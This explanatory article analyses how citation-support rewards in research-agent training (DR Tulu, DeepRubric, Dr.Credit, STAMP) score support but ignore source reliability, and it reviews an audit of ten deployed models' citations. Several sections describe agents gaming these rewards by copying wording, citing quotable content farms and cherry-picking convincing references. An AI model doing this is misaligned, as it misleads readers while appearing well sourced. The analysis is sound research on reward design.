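# Source reliability and citation-support rewards for research agents

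## What does a citation-support reward check?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps, then writes an answer or report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents, usually under the name "deep research", and university and company groups have released open ones. Readers rarely open every page a long report cites, so much of the report's credibility depends on its citations being right, and developers now train agents directly for this. One common method is a citation-support reward, the part of a training reward that scores whether the cited pages state what the report says they state. A page supports a claim if the page, taken at its word, backs the claim. Source reliability is a separate property, the likelihood that what a source states on the matter is true. A content farm (a site that publishes pages in bulk to rank in search results,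 with little concern for accuracy) can therefore support a claim as fully as a medical journal can.

### How a score becomes training

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an open research agent of eight billion parameters with a citation-support reward, and later projects adapted their design. The agent first learned to imitate about 16,000 example rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, from first search to final report. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent made eight attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, with up to ten calls to its search and browsing tools per attempt. A judge, which is a language model that scores an agent's output (here GPT-4.1-mini), then graded the reports.

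The main part of the grade comes from a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the question, such as a fact that a good answer should contain. The agent also receives smaller rewards for correct formatting, searching often enough and citations. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares eight attempts at a question by subtracting the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of the text in above-average attempts and lowers it for the rest. An attempt's reward therefore matters mainly in relation to the others, so if eight reports satisfy the rubric equally well, a small difference in their citation scores can decide which of them the agent comes to resemble.

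### DR Tulu's citation reward, step by step

Every text that a tool returns is stored under its own ID, whether it is a search-result excerpt, a paragraph from a scientific paper or the body of a web page. The agent must put each claim it wants to support inside a tag that lists the IDs of the relevant texts, and its instructions forbid made-up IDs. Once the report is complete, the scoring code extracts each claim and its list of cited IDs, which may be empty.

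For a claim with citations, the judge reads the stored texts for the cited IDs, joined into one passage, and rates how fully they support the claim: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, and 0 for none. Shao and colleagues call this score recall. A second call to the judge gives precision, which is 1 if the same passage is relevant to the claim and 0 if it is not. The judge compares the claim only with the stored text, and does not open the live page or look for other pages that might contradict the one cited.

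Claims without a citation need a separate rule, since otherwise an agent could avoid penalties by citing nothing. The judge uses the question and the whole answer to decide whether the claim needs a citation. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, for example because the sentence is a transition or a summary. Precision is 1 in both cases because no irrelevant source was cited.

The code then combines each claim's two scores into their harmonic mean, F1 = 2rp / (r + p), where r is recall and p is precision, and sets F1 to 0 when both are 0. Because precision is either 0 or 1, a claim's F1 can only be 1, two thirds, or 0. A partially supported claim gets two thirds, the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 1. The code averages these values over all claims in the report, cited and uncited, with equal weight.

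A last component needs no language model at all. It is the share of distinct cited IDs that resolve, meaning that they exist in the store, and it is 0 for a report without any citations. The final formula is

citation reward = 0.6 × (mean F1 over all claims) + 0.4 × (share of cited IDs that resolve).

A report that cites only texts the agent retrieved starts from 0.4, whatever those texts contain. The judge receives the texts cited for a claim as one passage, so a single supporting page is enough, and a second page that adds nothing doesn't lower the score as long as its ID is genuine. Uncited connecting sentences can score a full 1, which raises the average. These effects have little to do with source quality, but they show that the score only loosely tracks what a reader would call good citation practice.

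### A report with three claims

To illustrate the formula, suppose a report on a new tram line makes three claims, each citing a different page, and all three IDs are genuine. The first page gives the same opening year as the report, and the second gives the same length for the line. The third claim is that the tram carried 20,000 passengers a day in its first year, twice the forecast. The page cited for it gives the passenger figure and the year but doesn't mention a forecast.

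The judge rates the first two claims as fully supported, the third as partly supported, and all three pages as relevant. The F1 values are 1, 1 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.889, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.889 + 0.4 = 0.93. The table shows the same report with only the third claim changed. In the last row, the ID is invented, so the judge has no text to read, and recall and precision both count as 0.

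| Third claim | Recall | Precision | F1 | Mean F1 | IDs that resolve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page states all of it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Page states part of it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 3 of 3 | 0.93 |
| Page is unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 of 3 | 0.80 |
| No citation, though the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 |
| Invented ID | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

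The table sensibly ranks accurate citations highest and invented ones below no citation at all, but it doesn't account for who published the page. If the tram operator's annual report and an anonymous page written to attract search traffic both give the figure of 20,000, citing either one receives the same reward.

### Later versions of the formula

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the claim-level F1, its average over all claims and the 0.6 to 0.4 split, but broadened the format checks that make up the 0.4. The code multiplies the share of IDs that resolve by the share of cited claims that are not trivially short, meaning they have at least four words or similar units and at least 18 characters. It then scales the product according to how many different sources the report cites and how evenly the citations are spread through the text. A report needs at least six distinct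 valid citations to get full marks for the number of sources.

The tram report therefore scores slightly lower here. With three valid citations, its format part is between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the spread, and its citation reward is between 0.85 and 0.89. Even with perfect support for all three claims, the citation reward could not exceed 0.96. This reward gives an agent a reason to cite more pages, but the formula does not take into account which pages it cites.

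DeepRubric also gives its judge fairly lenient instructions. A statement counts as fully supported if most of its information comes from the snippet, and as partly supported if more than half does and the snippet omits or contradicts a small remainder. These definitions overlap, so a judge could reasonably give the third tram claim either grade. A statement can also count as fully supported when it includes a detail that the page never mentions.

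While DeepRubric's agent was being trained with the reward, it could search only a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. Zhu and colleagues switched to live web search for the evaluation. An agent trained this way has probably seen very few content farms before it goes online, so it has had little chance to learn either to cite them or to avoid them.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on DeepRubric's questions and rubrics with a stricter measure of support. Its citation reward again gives 0.4 to references that resolve and 0.6 to support, but each claim's support score is now the harmonic mean of how well the cited sources support the claim together and what fraction of them support it individually. This closes the gap in DR Tulu's pooling. If a claim cites two pages and only one backs it, joint support is 1 and the individual share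 is 0.5, so the claim scores 0.67 instead of the 1 it would get under DR Tulu's formula. The check is narrower in one respect, because its published definition has no counterpart to the test for missing citations.

The judge prompt is also stricter. The judge must split the claim into its material factual propositions and may give full marks only if the sources directly support each one, including every important qualifier. It must use only the supplied text. One of the closing rules is "Judge factual entailment, not writing quality or source authority." Source authority here means the standing of a publisher or author, which people often use as a proxy for reliability.

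That rule is good measurement practice. If the publisher's reputation affected the judgment of whether a sentence follows from a passage, the score would combine two quantities, and nobody could tell which one had changed it. But the rule also makes explicit what the other two designs leave implicit, that this component does not penalize citations to weak sources.

Source quality matters elsewhere in these projects, mostly before the reward applies. Shao and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to prefer authoritative sources, such as peer-reviewed papers, when it wrote example rollouts for DR Tulu to imitate. The prompt used to generate Dr.Credit's examples likewise included a request for authoritative evidence, but Zhu and colleagues then replaced it with a shorter prompt that lacks the phrase. Dr.Credit also has a separate reward for individual browsing steps, and there the judge may give credit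 when a "materially stronger source" confirms something the agent had already found. An agent can therefore learn to prefer reliable sources from its examples, and in Dr.Credit's case from its browsing reward, but the citation-support reward does nothing to maintain that preference.

### How much the citation part weighs

DeepRubric weights citations at 0.2 of the total reward, the rubric at 0.5, the general output format at 0.2 and searching at 0.1. Dr.Credit weights the rubric at 0.70, citations at 0.15, and format, searching and length at 0.05 each. A fault in one claim therefore changes the total very little. In the tram report, the missing forecast lowers the citation reward by 0.067, and the total by 0.013 under DeepRubric's weights. If the claim lost all its support but its ID stayed valid, the citation reward would fall by 0.2, and the total by 0.03 under Dr.Credit's weights.

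Such small amounts can still affect training because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The effect of a difference depends on its size relative to the spread among the eight attempts. The citation part can dominate when the attempts satisfy the rubric about equally well, but it will be close to noise when they differ widely. In longer reports, each claim is also a smaller fraction of the average, so one unsupported claim in a report with 36 claims lowers the citation reward by less than 0.02.

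The rubric could in principle catch some errors that the citation part of the reward misses. In DeepRubric, factual criteria come with supporting documents, and the judge scores whether the report contains the required content. This can catch errors only in facts that a person or model included in the rubric.

### Checking citations when the answer is known

Some research questions have a single correct answer, and a designer can tie the citation check to it. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial, puzzle-like questions in which the agent is supposed to identify several unnamed people, places or things on the way to a short final answer. If the reward depends only on that answer, an agent can guess it correctly from the last clue or two and never verify the rest.

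Their citation-aware rubric reward starts from the question instead of the report. Before training, a language model breaks the question into simple factual statements with placeholders for the unnamed entities. After each rollout, a judge works through them in three steps:

1. It checks whether the agent's final response names every entity in the statement.
2. It checks whether the content of the cited pages fully supports the statement with those names filled in. The code reads at most 20 cited addresses, so that an agent cannot raise its score by citing pages in bulk.
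3. For the supported statements, the code checks whether each connects to the final answer through a chain of shared entities.

The score is the share of statements that pass all three steps. This adds two tests to DR Tulu's approach. One is for completeness, since the agent cannot choose which claims it is scored on, and the other is for whether the evidence is connected. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the second test, the connection check, from the training of their four-billion-parameter agent, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. The agent had learned to find entities that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with the answer.

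The larger difference from the other designs is how the citation score enters the total. A correct final answer earns 0.7, and its citation score, measured relative to the best in the group, adds at most 0.3. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations. When Zhang and colleagues also gave citation credit to wrong answers, BrowseComp accuracy dropped to 13.3%, slightly below the 14.1% the same model reached before any reinforcement learning. Well-cited wrong answers were scoring higher than other attempts in their group, and the agent learned from them.

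That experiment is a useful warning for open-ended reports, where there is no answer key to exclude the wrong ones. But it doesn't test such reports directly, because its questions, output and reward all differ from theirs. Zhang and colleagues say their method depends on the structure of the artificial questions and may not carry over directly to open-ended training.

### Why designers reward support

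A report on treatments for a rare disease, for example, has no standard answer to be graded against, so rewarding truth would require an expert or further investigation for each claim. Checking whether the cited text supports a claim is much easier, because the judge only has to compare the claim in the report with the cited text in the store.

Fairly small models seem able to do this. Shao and colleagues replaced their GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had trained the agent, for citation scoring, rubric scoring and rubric writing. After 1,000 steps, the agent averaged 58.3 over four benchmarks. It averaged 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues reviewed a larger judge's decisions on 164 statements from ten rollouts and agreed with 95.1% of its verdicts on whether the cited pages supported the statements. Ten rollouts are few,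 and the statements were simpler than most sentences in a research report, so the figure is only a rough indication.

Checking citations can still take many judge calls. DR Tulu's finished agent gives about 36 citations per answer on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. If each citation belongs to a separate claim, two judge calls per claim across the 256 reports in a training step come to roughly 18,000 calls. These calls slowed training so much that Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after step 650, by which point it had stopped improving. They later found that citation quality was dropping and switched the reward on again from step 3,350 to the end of training at step 4,000. The burden depends heavily on the set-up, though. In Dr.Credit's comparison run that scored only final reports, scoring the rubric and citations together took an average of 2.4 seconds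 per rollout.

The reward's effect on citations is hard to establish. During DR Tulu's reinforcement learning, citation precision on the literature benchmark rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4 for precision and 43.1 for recall. But the rubric reward was also active throughout training, so DR Tulu's gains can't be attributed to the citation reward alone. A controlled comparison between steps 650 and 1,300 found no overall benefit from the citation reward, with a benchmark average of 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. Because that comparison started after 650 steps of training with the reward, it provides little evidence about the early phase. The later drop in citation quality suggests that the reward at least helps maintain it.

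The least controversial merit of a citation-support reward is that it protects against invented citations. A simple lookup in the store detects a false ID with certainty, and the agent loses on both parts of the formula. This is a real gain for a technology with a reputation for making up references, and readers can check that a cited source exists by following the link.

The same incentive encourages the agent to stay close to the wording of its sources, because repeating what the page says is the safest way to earn full support. DeepRubric's instructions to the judge even describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to parts of the snippet. Shao and colleagues identify verbatim copying of retrieved text as a way to raise citation precision, and they rely on negative rubric items to suppress it. Those items can discourage the agent from copying sentences, but not from adopting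 the claims those sentences make.

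## Why does the reward not favour true claims over false ones?

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) formally defined the relation that a citation-support reward measures, and they deliberately left truth out of the definition. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, they called a sentence s attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The system must supply P along with the sentence, and the sentence must make sense in its context.

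Their running example is a conversation about the musician George Harrison. "He was 25 years old" has to be expanded into "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before anyone can test it. A Wikipedia passage that dates his birth to February 1943 and the album to November 1968 supports the expanded sentence, since a listener can do the subtraction. If the passage wrongly gave his birth year as 1933, the test would accept the false claim that he was 35 and reject the true one.

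Rashkin and colleagues say they avoid judging whether a sentence is factual. Judging factuality would require a second measure alongside theirs, such as source quality, and they assume that a system's developers may select its sources for trustworthiness. This assumption suited their experiments, which fixed the source in advance. For instance, a summarizer received a news article, and a caption writer received a table. Such a model can improve its score only by changing the sentence. A research agent also chooses the page, so it can improve its score by finding one that more easily supports its sentence.

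### What human raters contributed

Before language models did the grading, people did, and their instructions went somewhat beyond support. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and quote from pages through a text-based browser. In about 21,500 comparisons, a person chose between two answers with references. The instructions emphasized that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. Raters could record detailed annotations, but training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equally good. Source quality therefore affected training only as one of several influences on the rater's overall preference.

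On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, the largest WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, beating GPT-3 on both measures. Nakano and colleagues credit an incentive to prefer reliable sources, which came partly from their instructions and partly from filtering by the Bing search engine. The model still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers suspected that the training questions, mostly from a Reddit forum, had not prepared the model for questions designed to mislead.

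A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described DeepMind's GopherCite in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite answers a question and backs the answer with a verbatim quote from a page found through Google. The system passed pages to the model regardless of their source. Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. They were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. This added a small truth check to the support rating, but only for falsehoods the rater recognized.

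Raters judged GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. On TruthfulQA, however, the model was no more truthful than before. Menick and colleagues explain that a claim can count as "supported" because a document states it, even if it is true only in a fictional world. They also found that the model could pick misleading evidence from authoritative collections, so citing a reliable source does not guarantee that a claim is true.

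Comparing the two TruthfulQA results can't isolate the effect of WebGPT's instruction about trustworthy references, because the two systems also searched differently, were trained on different data and started from different models.

A citation-support reward replaces raters like GopherCite's with a judge that compares the claim with the stored text. If the judge is a language model, it may still reject a false claim that conflicts with its training, but Dr.Credit, for one, instructs its judge to use only the supplied text. Rejecting a supported claim because it is false would therefore count as a grading error in Dr.Credit, whereas for GopherCite's raters it was an imperfect check on truth.

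### Swapping one source in the tram report

The tram report from the previous section received a citation reward of 0.93 under DR Tulu's formula, with two claims fully supported and one partly. Its second claim gives the length of the line. Suppose the true length is 14 km, and the agent cites the transport agency's website, which gives that figure. In another attempt, the agent finds a figure of 17 km on a content farm, and writes and cites that instead. The judge again finds full support and the ID is again genuine, so the reward is still 0.93.

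The table adds two more cases. In one, the agent writes the correct length but cites the content farm. In the other, it writes only that the line is 14 km long and cites an agency document that gives 14 km for the passenger route and a higher figure with the depot branch included. The judge might reasonably call that partial support.

| Length in the report | Cited page | Support for the length | Citation reward |
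|---|---|---|---|
| 14 km (true) | Agency page that gives 14 km | Full | 0.93 |
| 17 km (false) | Content farm that gives 17 km | Full | 0.93 |
| 14 km (true) | Agency document with a qualification the report omits | Partial | 0.87 |
| 14 km (true) | Content farm that gives 17 km | None | 0.73 |

The false claim scores as well as the best true one and better than the other two. This can happen because the score for a cited claim with a valid ID depends only on the claim and the cited text, not on who published the text or how long the line actually is. If two equally clear pages disagree, an agent earns the same score for following either.

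The citation reward doesn't favour false claims either. An agent that found both pages could write that the agency gives 14 km and another site gives 17 km, cite each page for its own figure, and receive full support. That sentence would be the most useful one for a reader, but it takes an extra search and earns no extra citation reward.

Nakano and colleagues distinguish false statements that occur because a model fails at its training objective from "imitative falsehoods", which the objective itself encourages, even with unlimited data and computing power. Most hallucinations, which are plausible-looking inventions, are of the first kind. A citation-support reward discourages them because no page supports an invented figure. The 17 km figure is an imitative falsehood under this reward. The agent did what the formula rewards, so a longer training run or a more accurate judge would not remove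 the error.

### How training could come to favour weaker pages

If reliable and unreliable pages always earned equal scores, the citation reward would not affect which ones an agent chose. Training would push the agent towards unreliable pages only if full support for a claim were easier to find on them. There are reasons to expect this on at least some subjects.

Retrieval probably favours content farms over primary documents, meaning the original reports or datasets that others draw on. A content farm writes its pages to match the queries people type, so those pages should tend to appear near the top of the search results. DR Tulu's agent has a limited number of tool calls, and it can cite a search-result excerpt without opening the page. If the excerpt already contains the answer, the agent needs only one call. A primary document usually takes at least one more, and if it is a scanned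 file that the browsing tool can't read, the agent has no text to cite.

The source's wording also affects the reward. A page written to answer "how long is the tram line" probably contains a sentence that the agent can repeat almost unchanged. The agency's annual report may spread the same information over several sections, with exclusions and footnotes. An agent that condenses those sections can easily drop a qualification and receive only partial support, as in the third row of the table.

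Suppose eight attempts at the tram question do equally well on everything except citations. Four cite the content farm and get a citation reward of 0.93, and four cite the agency document and get 0.87. If citations make up a fifth of the total reward, as in DeepRubric, the totals differ by only 0.013. But GRPO divides each total's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which here is half that gap, so the content-farm attempts end up at +1 and the agency attempts at −1. Training then raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in the content-farm attempts, including the search query and the decision to cite that page.

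This example deliberately shows the effect at full strength. Larger differences in the rubric scores would weaken it, and an agent that copied the agency's qualification along with the figure would lose no reward. The effect should also vary by subject. Shao and colleagues gave DR Tulu a separate tool that returns paragraphs from scientific papers, which makes them as easy to quote as a blog post. The agent uses this tool for 90% of its tool calls on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. On DeepResearchBench, whose questions are more general, web search and browsing account for about 55% of calls, so the agent is more exposed to the effect.

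This argument rests on the formula and a plausible assumption about which pages rank well and are easy to quote, not on a measurement. A direct test would be to train the same agent with and without the citation reward and have people rate the reliability of the pages it cites before and after training. Shao and colleagues did train with and without the reward from step 650 onwards, but they compared average benchmark scores, which don't show whether the sources became better or worse.

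### Passing the credit back to the searches

GRPO normally applies an attempt's normalized reward, called its advantage, equally to every action in the attempt. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) points out that this is crude for search. In its data, 83.5% of the steps in correct attempts found none of the evidence the question required, yet those steps were reinforced as much as the useful ones. *STAMP* uses citations to decide which steps deserve more reinforcement.

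Each training question comes with a graph of hidden entities and the relations between them. After an attempt, a judge checks which cited pages support each entity and relation. Every supported item is worth 0.03 in credit, divided equally among the cited pages that support it, and each page's share goes to the step where its address first appeared. A step can receive at most 0.10 in credit. If the attempt scored above its group's average, training multiplies the step's advantage by one plus its credit. If it scored below, the multiplier is one minus the credit, so a useful search in a failed attempt receives a milder penalty.

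The method improved the agent's accuracy over GRPO alone, from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart, and from 70% to 73% on xbench-DS, another set of search questions. Xu and colleagues report no measure of the quality of the cited sources.

The reward divides credit among searches without regard to source quality. If an official page and a content farm both support a relation and the agent cites both, the searches that found them receive 0.015 each. If the agent cites only the content farm, the search that found it receives the full 0.03. The agent can therefore learn to phrase queries that bring up quotable pages, whoever publishes them.

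STAMP does guard against false facts. Before training, a judge checks that each relation in the graph holds, that it is still current, and that evidence from two paths agrees. A search that returns a content farm with the wrong length would earn no credit, because the graph contains the right one. Credit doesn't depend on who published a page, but the page must state a fact that has already passed the judge's check.

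That protection depends on having the graph. For an open-ended report, a designer might instead reward searches that found support for the report's own claims. The query that found the 17 km page would then earn as much as one that found the agency's page, so the citation reward's weakness would affect the search strategy as well as the final text. Xu and colleagues did not test such a version.

In Dr.Credit, Zhu and colleagues use the rubric, instead of a graph of known facts, to reward searches in open-ended research. When the agent opens a page, a judge estimates how much the page adds towards each rubric item beyond the support already collected in that attempt. The credit also goes to earlier searches that returned the page's address, and a search can earn a little more for useful excerpts from pages the agent never opened. With these signals, the average score on four benchmarks was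 61.7, compared with 58.2 for GRPO on final reports alone.

The order in which the agent opens pages can affect what the judge credits. If a rubric item only requires the length of the tram line and the agent opens the content farm first, 17 km can enter the record as accepted support. The judge may then see little new in the agency's page when the agent opens it later. The reward can give credit when a materially stronger source confirms an earlier finding, which could help an agent that checks its facts, but here the stronger source contradicts the finding. The judge would have to notice the conflict and treat the correction as new support.

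### Can the other parts of the reward catch the error?

The rubric usually carries the most weight in the reward, but in DR Tulu's training it is not an independent check on facts, because it draws on the same web as the agent. Before training, the system searches the web for each general-interest question, and a language model writes the rubric using only the top ten results as evidence. If the content farm is among them, the rubric could require an answer to give the length as 17 km, and a report with the correct length would then lose marks.

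DR Tulu also adds rubric items during training, after a language model has read all eight attempts and what their searches returned. This can expose a mistake that only some attempts make. If six reports give 14 km and two give 17 km, a new item may reward the right figure. But the model is told to write criteria that separate better attempts from worse ones, and the code removes any item on which all the attempts score the same. If all eight reports copied the same wrong figure, a new item could not distinguish between them on that point.

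Shao and colleagues checked the facts in their rubrics. About 56% of the initial items and 52% of those added during training made a specific factual claim, while the rest only named a topic or quality. A language model with access to search gave the factual items average scores of 0.97 and 1.00 out of 1 respectively, compared with 0.94 for items written without search. This is fairly good evidence that outright errors in the rubrics are rare, but it is weakened by the fact that the checker also relied on web search and was told not to deduct marks for claims it could not verify.

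The bigger limitation is probably that the rubric covers too few claims. DR Tulu keeps at most five of the added rubric items per question, and the prompt for the initial rubric specifies at least five main items. Each item can bundle several requirements, but a long report contains dozens of cited claims, and many of them will have no rubric item that could correct them.

An answer key is a much stronger check where one exists. Zhang and colleagues give no citation credit to attempts with a wrong final answer, and STAMP can be added to a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. STAMP's data suggest that support and correctness often occur together on questions with an answer key. Accuracy was 18.0% for attempts that found none of the target evidence, 30.8% for those that found only entities, and 69.1% for those that verified a relation. These figures come from questions whose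 target facts had already passed a truth check, so they are weak evidence about support from arbitrary pages. A person who asks for a report on tram policy also has no answer key to give the agent.

Human raters who prefer well-sourced reports could in principle supply what the formula lacks, but the early systems give limited grounds for optimism. Menick and colleagues observed that raters comparing GopherCite's answers with human-written ones often chose on structure rather than content. The reward model trained on such ratings received only the quote the system had selected, without the rest of the document, so it could not detect a quote taken out of context.

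Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

The WebGPT paper also warns that citations make answers look more authoritative. Together with automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, this could lead users to trust WebGPT more than they should. The paper does not measure this effect. If raters react the same way, a reward based on their preferences could favour a report just for having citations, and the content farm's page would help the tram report look well researched.

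Both teams suggest a possible remedy called debate, a form of training in which models look for evidence for and against a claim. An opponent rewarded for challenging the tram report would have good reason to find the agency's page and point out the conflict between 14 km and 17 km. The judge would then have to decide which page to believe.

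## How often do deployed systems cite unsuitable sources?

The more often agents cite weak pages, the more this blind spot matters. Most audits of commercial systems check only whether the cited page supports the sentence, which the reward already measures. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also scored source suitability, meaning whether a type of source is credible enough for the subject. A personal blog may be fine for a recipe but not for a question about medication. Of the 761,495 citations in their dataset, CiteTrace, 27.1% were to an unsuitable type of source, and 30.6% misrepresented the page they cited.

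### The questions and the models

Seo and colleagues took their questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose communities where a good answer takes expertise, companies have an interest in shaping opinion, and the answer affects a real decision. The subjects include medicine, law, personal finance, programming and home improvement. The researchers took 400 well-rated questions from each community, 11,200 in all, and gave the models only the title of each post because people tend to type short questions.

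Seo and colleagues put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity between 26 March and 9 April 2026, each with its provider's own search tool. They asked for an accurate and comprehensive answer and gave no preference about sources or citation style. The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers tried to download every cited page and could score 761,495 of the citations.

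The models averaged between 5 and 13 scorable citations per response, so these responses are closer to quick search answers than to a research agent's long reports.

### Three scores for each citation

GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge and labels each question, each page and how the page relates to the sentence citing it. These labels produce three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure.

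The purpose score compares what the question asks for with what the page is for. The judge sorts questions into five intents (fact, explanation, instruction, comparison and opinion) and pages into six purposes (to promote, inform, instruct, report, discuss or give an opinion). A fixed matrix gives the score for each pairing. For a factual question, an informative page scores 5, a news report 4, a how-to guide 3, a discussion 2, and a promotional or opinion page 1. For an opinion question, an opinion page scores 5 and a discussion 4.

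The suitability score comes from a second matrix, which combines the subject of the cited page with the type of publisher:

| Subject of the page | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Legal | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Education | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
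| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Technical | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Social and professional | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums score 5 for code because programmers test and correct each other's answers on sites such as Stack Overflow. The matrix's scores depend on the subject, unlike those of benchmarks such as SourceBench, which grade every page by the same criteria. To check the values, Seo and colleagues asked ten specialists per subject to rate the six publisher types independently. The specialists' consensus differed from the matrix by less than two points in every cell.

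The fidelity score is closest to a citation-support reward. A sentence scores 5 if the page supports it, 4 if it overstates the page, 3 if the page argues the opposite, 2 if it takes related material out of context, and 1 if its main claim is not on the page. The order is odd because a citation to a page that argues the opposite counts as a pass. Counting these citations, 1.1% of the total, as failures would raise the fidelity failure rate only from 30.6% to 31.7%.

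### What the ten models cited

Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of the scored citations and companies 21.1%. Official institutions supplied 17.5% and research papers 8.8%. Purpose was rarely a problem, with a failure rate of 5.1%, because most of the cited pages exist to inform. The other two scores varied widely between models:

| Model | Suitability failures | Fidelity failures | Official sources | Blogs and social media | Responses with any failure |
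|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% | 41.8% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.2% | 44.9% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 89.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.6% | 42.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 96.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 24.8% | 40.5% | 19.8% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| Sonar | 30.0% | 34.1% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 71.3% |
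| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 31.5% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 13.1% | 11.8% | 34.5% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.5% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 82.7% |

The last column gives the share of responses in which at least one citation failed on at least one score. The shares range from 71.3% to 96.1%, and they are high partly because a response with many citations has many chances to fail. Seo and colleagues describe them as "up to 90%" of users in some places and "up to 96%" in another, but they are shares of responses, not users. Counting only suitability failures, the share ranges from 21.9% for GPT-5 to 70.6% for Claude Sonnet.

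### What a fidelity score misses

Two examples from the study show how a reward based on its fidelity score would favour a less suitable source. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku cited a fitness app's blog for a list of risks such as dizziness and bruising. The citation scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability. When asked about a claim that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% did not die and cited an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That citation scored 5 for suitability but 1 for fidelity, because the percentage doesn't appear on the page.

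The low fidelity score is questionable. The CDC page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which works out to a survival rate of 99.4%. The definition by Rashkin and colleagues allows a reader to do that kind of arithmetic, as in their example of George Harrison's age. A judge that looks for the figure itself penalizes an agent for calculating it from official data but not for repeating it from a blog.

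Across the whole dataset, 19.8% of citations failed only on suitability. At least 73% of the unsuitable citations therefore passed on fidelity, compared with 69% of all citations, so a fidelity score barely helps identify citations from unsuitable sources.

The pass rate may be slightly higher because weak pages are easier to quote, as the previous section suggested. But it could also come from the mix of models, since the two Claude models supply 22% of the citations and cite many blogs with high fidelity.

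CiteTrace cannot show that citation-support rewards cause unsuitable citations, because it compares finished products whose training differs in many ways. Its nearest equivalent to a controlled comparison is between Perplexity's two models. Sonar Reasoning Pro's fidelity failure rate is 16 percentage points lower than Sonar's, but its suitability failure rate is 1.5 points higher.

### Does the provider determine the sources?

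Seo and colleagues lean towards the view that a provider's search engine largely determines which sources its models cite. In their analysis, the provider accounts for 88% of the variance in fidelity and about 96% of the variance in suitability and purpose. If they are right, rewarding a model for choosing better sources may achieve little.

Those percentages describe only the differences between the ten models' averages. Which model produced a citation explains about 9% of the overall variation in fidelity scores, 4% in suitability and 0.3% in purpose, so nearly all the variation is between citations from the same model. Even if providers made no difference, grouping ten models into five pairs would be expected to explain about 44% of the differences between averages by chance. The observed shares are well above that, so models from the same provider do resemble each other, but the provider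 explains only a small part of the differences in quality between individual citations.

Besides a search engine, models from one provider probably also share things such as training data and methods. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini use the same search tool, yet 41.8% of GPT-5's citations are to official sources, compared with 31.2% of GPT-5 mini's. This suggests that the model has some influence on which sources are cited, and that training could change it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of search and generation.

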